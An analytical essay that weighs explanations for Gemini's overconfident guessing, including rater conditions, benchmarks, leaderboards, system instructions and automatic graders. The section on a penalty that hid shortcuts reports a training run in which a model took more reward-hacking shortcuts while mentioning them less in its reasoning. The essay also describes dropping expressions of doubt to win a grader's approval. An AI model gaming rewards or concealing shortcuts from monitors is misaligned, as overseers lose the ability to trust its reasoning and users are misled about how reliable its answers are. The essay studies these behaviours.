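How Gemini 4 Argon compares with GPT-6 Astra depends on the scoring. Argon trails by 13 points on right answers alone, 50% to 63%. When Artificial Analysis subtracts wrong answers, Argon scores 42 and Astra 43. A developer judged on right answers alone would want Argon to guess more, but would have little reason to change it if wrong answers were subtracted.

This theory explains several things that Google's rating conditions don't. It predicts that chatbots from every developer will guess, since developers all want to do well on the same benchmarks, and most models in 2025 did guess. It also predicts guessing both before and after December 2024, and a decline once an influential benchmark penalizes it. AA-Omniscience appeared in November 2025 and now counts towards Artificial Analysis' overall ranking. Artificial Analysis attributed Argon's gain in that ranking partly to fewer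 hallucinations.

The timing fits the theory well, but Google may have reduced guessing because its customers wanted that, regardless of what the benchmarks measured. The theory also doesn't explain why Claude 4.5 Haiku guessed so much less than Gemini. Both companies faced the same benchmarks, so developers evidently had a choice about how much their models guessed.

Some errors arise before raters are involved. Kalai and colleagues show that even a model trained only to imitate text will get some facts wrong. If a fifth of the birthdays in its training text appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong, because birthdays follow no pattern that would let it work them out. This explains the gaps in models' knowledge but doesn't explain why their answers don't acknowledge those gaps.

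Public leaderboards based on votes may push chatbots in the same direction as bad rating. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, training a model on votes from one such leaderboard, Chatbot Arena, made people more likely to accept its wrong answers. If companies tune their chatbots to win these votes, the result could look just like the effect of hurried rating. But it should appear in every chatbot whose developer cares about the leaderboard, and giving Google's raters more time wouldn't remove it.

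### Rules and example answers

Google can also change Gemini's style deliberately, by training the model to follow a written policy or by starting each conversation with system instructions that the user normally doesn't see.

Google's policy and poor rating should affect Gemini's confidence on different topics. Raters who don't understand cardiology may reward overconfident answers about it, but they don't need expertise to judge an answer about which party to vote for. If Gemini is reticent about elections and definite about the moon landing, as Google's code requires, the code is a better explanation than poor rating. Google asked for a neutral tone as early as its February 2023 memo to employees, so this kind of hedging should also appear well before December 2024. Other companies' chatbots should hedge differently from Gemini on topics where their rules differ from Google's.

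If system instructions explain Gemini's style, the style should change as soon as the instructions do, with no new training. *Measuring Personality Drift Across LLM Model Versions* describes using three added instructions to correct differences in how chatbots from different companies dealt with risk, explanations and opinions. If the same model hedges more in the Gemini app than when a programmer uses it without the app, the app's instructions are a likely reason.

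Instructions are less effective at preventing guessing. AA-Omniscience told Gemini 3 Pro to decline unless it was confident, but it mostly answered anyway. That habit must have come from training, though not necessarily from raters.

Researchers at Google DeepMind have narrowed down which part of training matters for safety. In June 2026 they took early versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, which had learned only to continue text, and gave them supervised fine-tuning on Google's usual example answers, but left out the later stages, including reinforcement learning. They compared these models with the released versions.

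On the safety tests, the two kinds of model gave unsafe answers at similar rates and refused similar shares of harmless requests that looked dangerous. The researchers hadn't expected this and warned that it may not hold for other companies' models or future versions of Gemini.

If reinforcement learning changes these habits so little, raters who choose between two answers probably have little influence on what Gemini refuses to discuss. People who write or correct example answers could have much more. If Google used the super raters' rewrites in fine-tuning, those rewrites could matter more than the comparisons that most of the complaints were about.

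But the tests didn't measure confident wording or hedges about facts. Reinforcement learning might barely affect refusals and still teach a model to leave out words like "may". So the result is a good reason to look for the source of Gemini's caution in its training examples, but it is only weak evidence about where its confidence comes from.

### The penalty that hid shortcuts

Automatic raters could also give a chatbot a misleading style, even if no tired human raters were involved. Google described a small-scale case of this in its October 2026 safety findings on Gemini 4 Argon.

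Many models write out their reasoning before answering, and developers read it to see how a model reached its answer. During training, models sometimes find shortcuts that earn a reward without doing the task properly, which is called reward hacking. For example, a model asked to write a program might write one that just prints the results the test expects.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Google analyzed the run in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), and Cheng (2026) quoted the main results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words about shortcuts in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

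If the signs are a good guide to the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end of training for every 100 at the start. The shortcuts the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. The model would still have mentioned most of its shortcuts, so the 61% drop in wording probably means that it mentioned many of them more briefly.

In a similar run where the penalty was calculated without using the reasoning, the model still mentioned shortcuts about as often as before. So the penalty is probably why the mentions stopped in the other run. Google cited this result as a reason not to penalize the content of a model's reasoning.

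The same thing could happen to hedges. "I'm not certain, but I think it's 28.0" shows a grader that the answer is a guess. If the grader takes off points for visible doubt more reliably than for errors, a model can improve its score by deleting "I'm not certain" and keeping the guess. It would sound more confident without being more accurate. A human rater who can't check the answer might reward the same change, but this case shows that it can happen without human raters.

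This may not apply to Gemini's users. The run was small and wasn't part of any model Google released. It affected shortcuts in private reasoning rather than facts in answers. Still, Cheng noted that Gemini models are better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning, so a careless penalty might change Gemini's wording more easily.

Automatic raters aren't a completely separate explanation either, since some of them imitate people's preferences. An automatic rater that uses written criteria is a better test of this explanation. If Google rewrote the criteria and Gemini's confidence changed while the human raters' conditions stayed the same, the automatic rater would be the more likely cause.

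### Telling the causes apart

The explanations overlap, but they predict different things about other companies' chatbots and about what happened after December 2024, when GlobalLogic's raters lost the right to skip prompts outside their expertise.

| Cause | Other developers' chatbots | Gemini before and after December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Hurried or unqualified raters | Similar overconfidence wherever raters work under similar conditions | More overconfidence afterwards, mainly in specialist subjects |
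| Benchmarks that reward guessing | Guessing by most chatbots, with less once benchmarks penalize it | Guessing in both periods, with no jump at that date |
| Leaderboards based on votes | A similar style in chatbots that compete for the same votes | No jump at that date |
| Google's policy and system instructions | Differences that follow each company's rules | Changes when Google changes the rules |
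| Safety training | Refusals and disclaimers that vary with each company's examples | Changes with new example answers |
| Automatic raters | Similar habits wherever graders share a flaw | Changes when Google changes its graders |

GPT-5's rate of 81% is some evidence against blaming GlobalLogic or Appen in particular for Gemini's guessing, because OpenAI's model guessed nearly the same amount. It is weaker evidence against blaming poor rating conditions in general. OpenAI also pays people to judge answers, and the 2025 survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity found rushed work at suppliers across the industry, so similar bad practices might explain the guessing in both models.

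Model size doesn't seem to explain much of the tendency to guess. The Decoder reports that larger models know more but don't have consistently lower hallucination rates. Llama 3.1 405B did better on AA-Omniscience than some much newer models. So the tendency probably depends more on how a company trains its model, which leaves raters, benchmarks and automatic graders all as possible explanations.

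The measurements can't show whether the December 2024 rule made a difference, because every version of Gemini tested came out after it. Testing the rule's effect would require giving the same questions to a version from before the rule. Even then, a simple before-and-after comparison wouldn't isolate that effect, because Google changes many things between versions.

Comparing subjects and companies would help test whether the rule explains a rise in Gemini's hallucination rate. Suppose the rate rose from 70% to 85% in medicine after the rule, but only from 70% to 75% in subjects that most raters could judge. If a rival's rate rose by 5 points in both, the extra 10-point rise in medicine would be specific to Gemini's answers in a specialist subject, as we would expect if the raters' complaint were right. If Gemini's rate rose equally in every subject, the rule would be a poor explanation.

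Gemini's drop in guessing in 2026 is harder to explain if raters' conditions determine its style. Google doesn't appear to have announced longer time limits or an end to the ban on skipping. If conditions stayed much the same, Google reduced guessing some other way, perhaps by changing the rewards or relying less on people's ratings. If Google improved the conditions without announcing it, the drop would instead support what the raters said. Public information doesn't show which happened.

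Google could test whether raters' comparisons cause the guessing more easily than anyone else, because it already has versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash that went through supervised fine-tuning but not reinforcement learning. If these versions guess as often on AA-Omniscience as the released models, raters' comparisons are unlikely to be the main cause, and Google should look at the example answers it used for fine-tuning instead. If they guess much less, the cause is in the later stages of training, where people's choices are one of several sources of reward.
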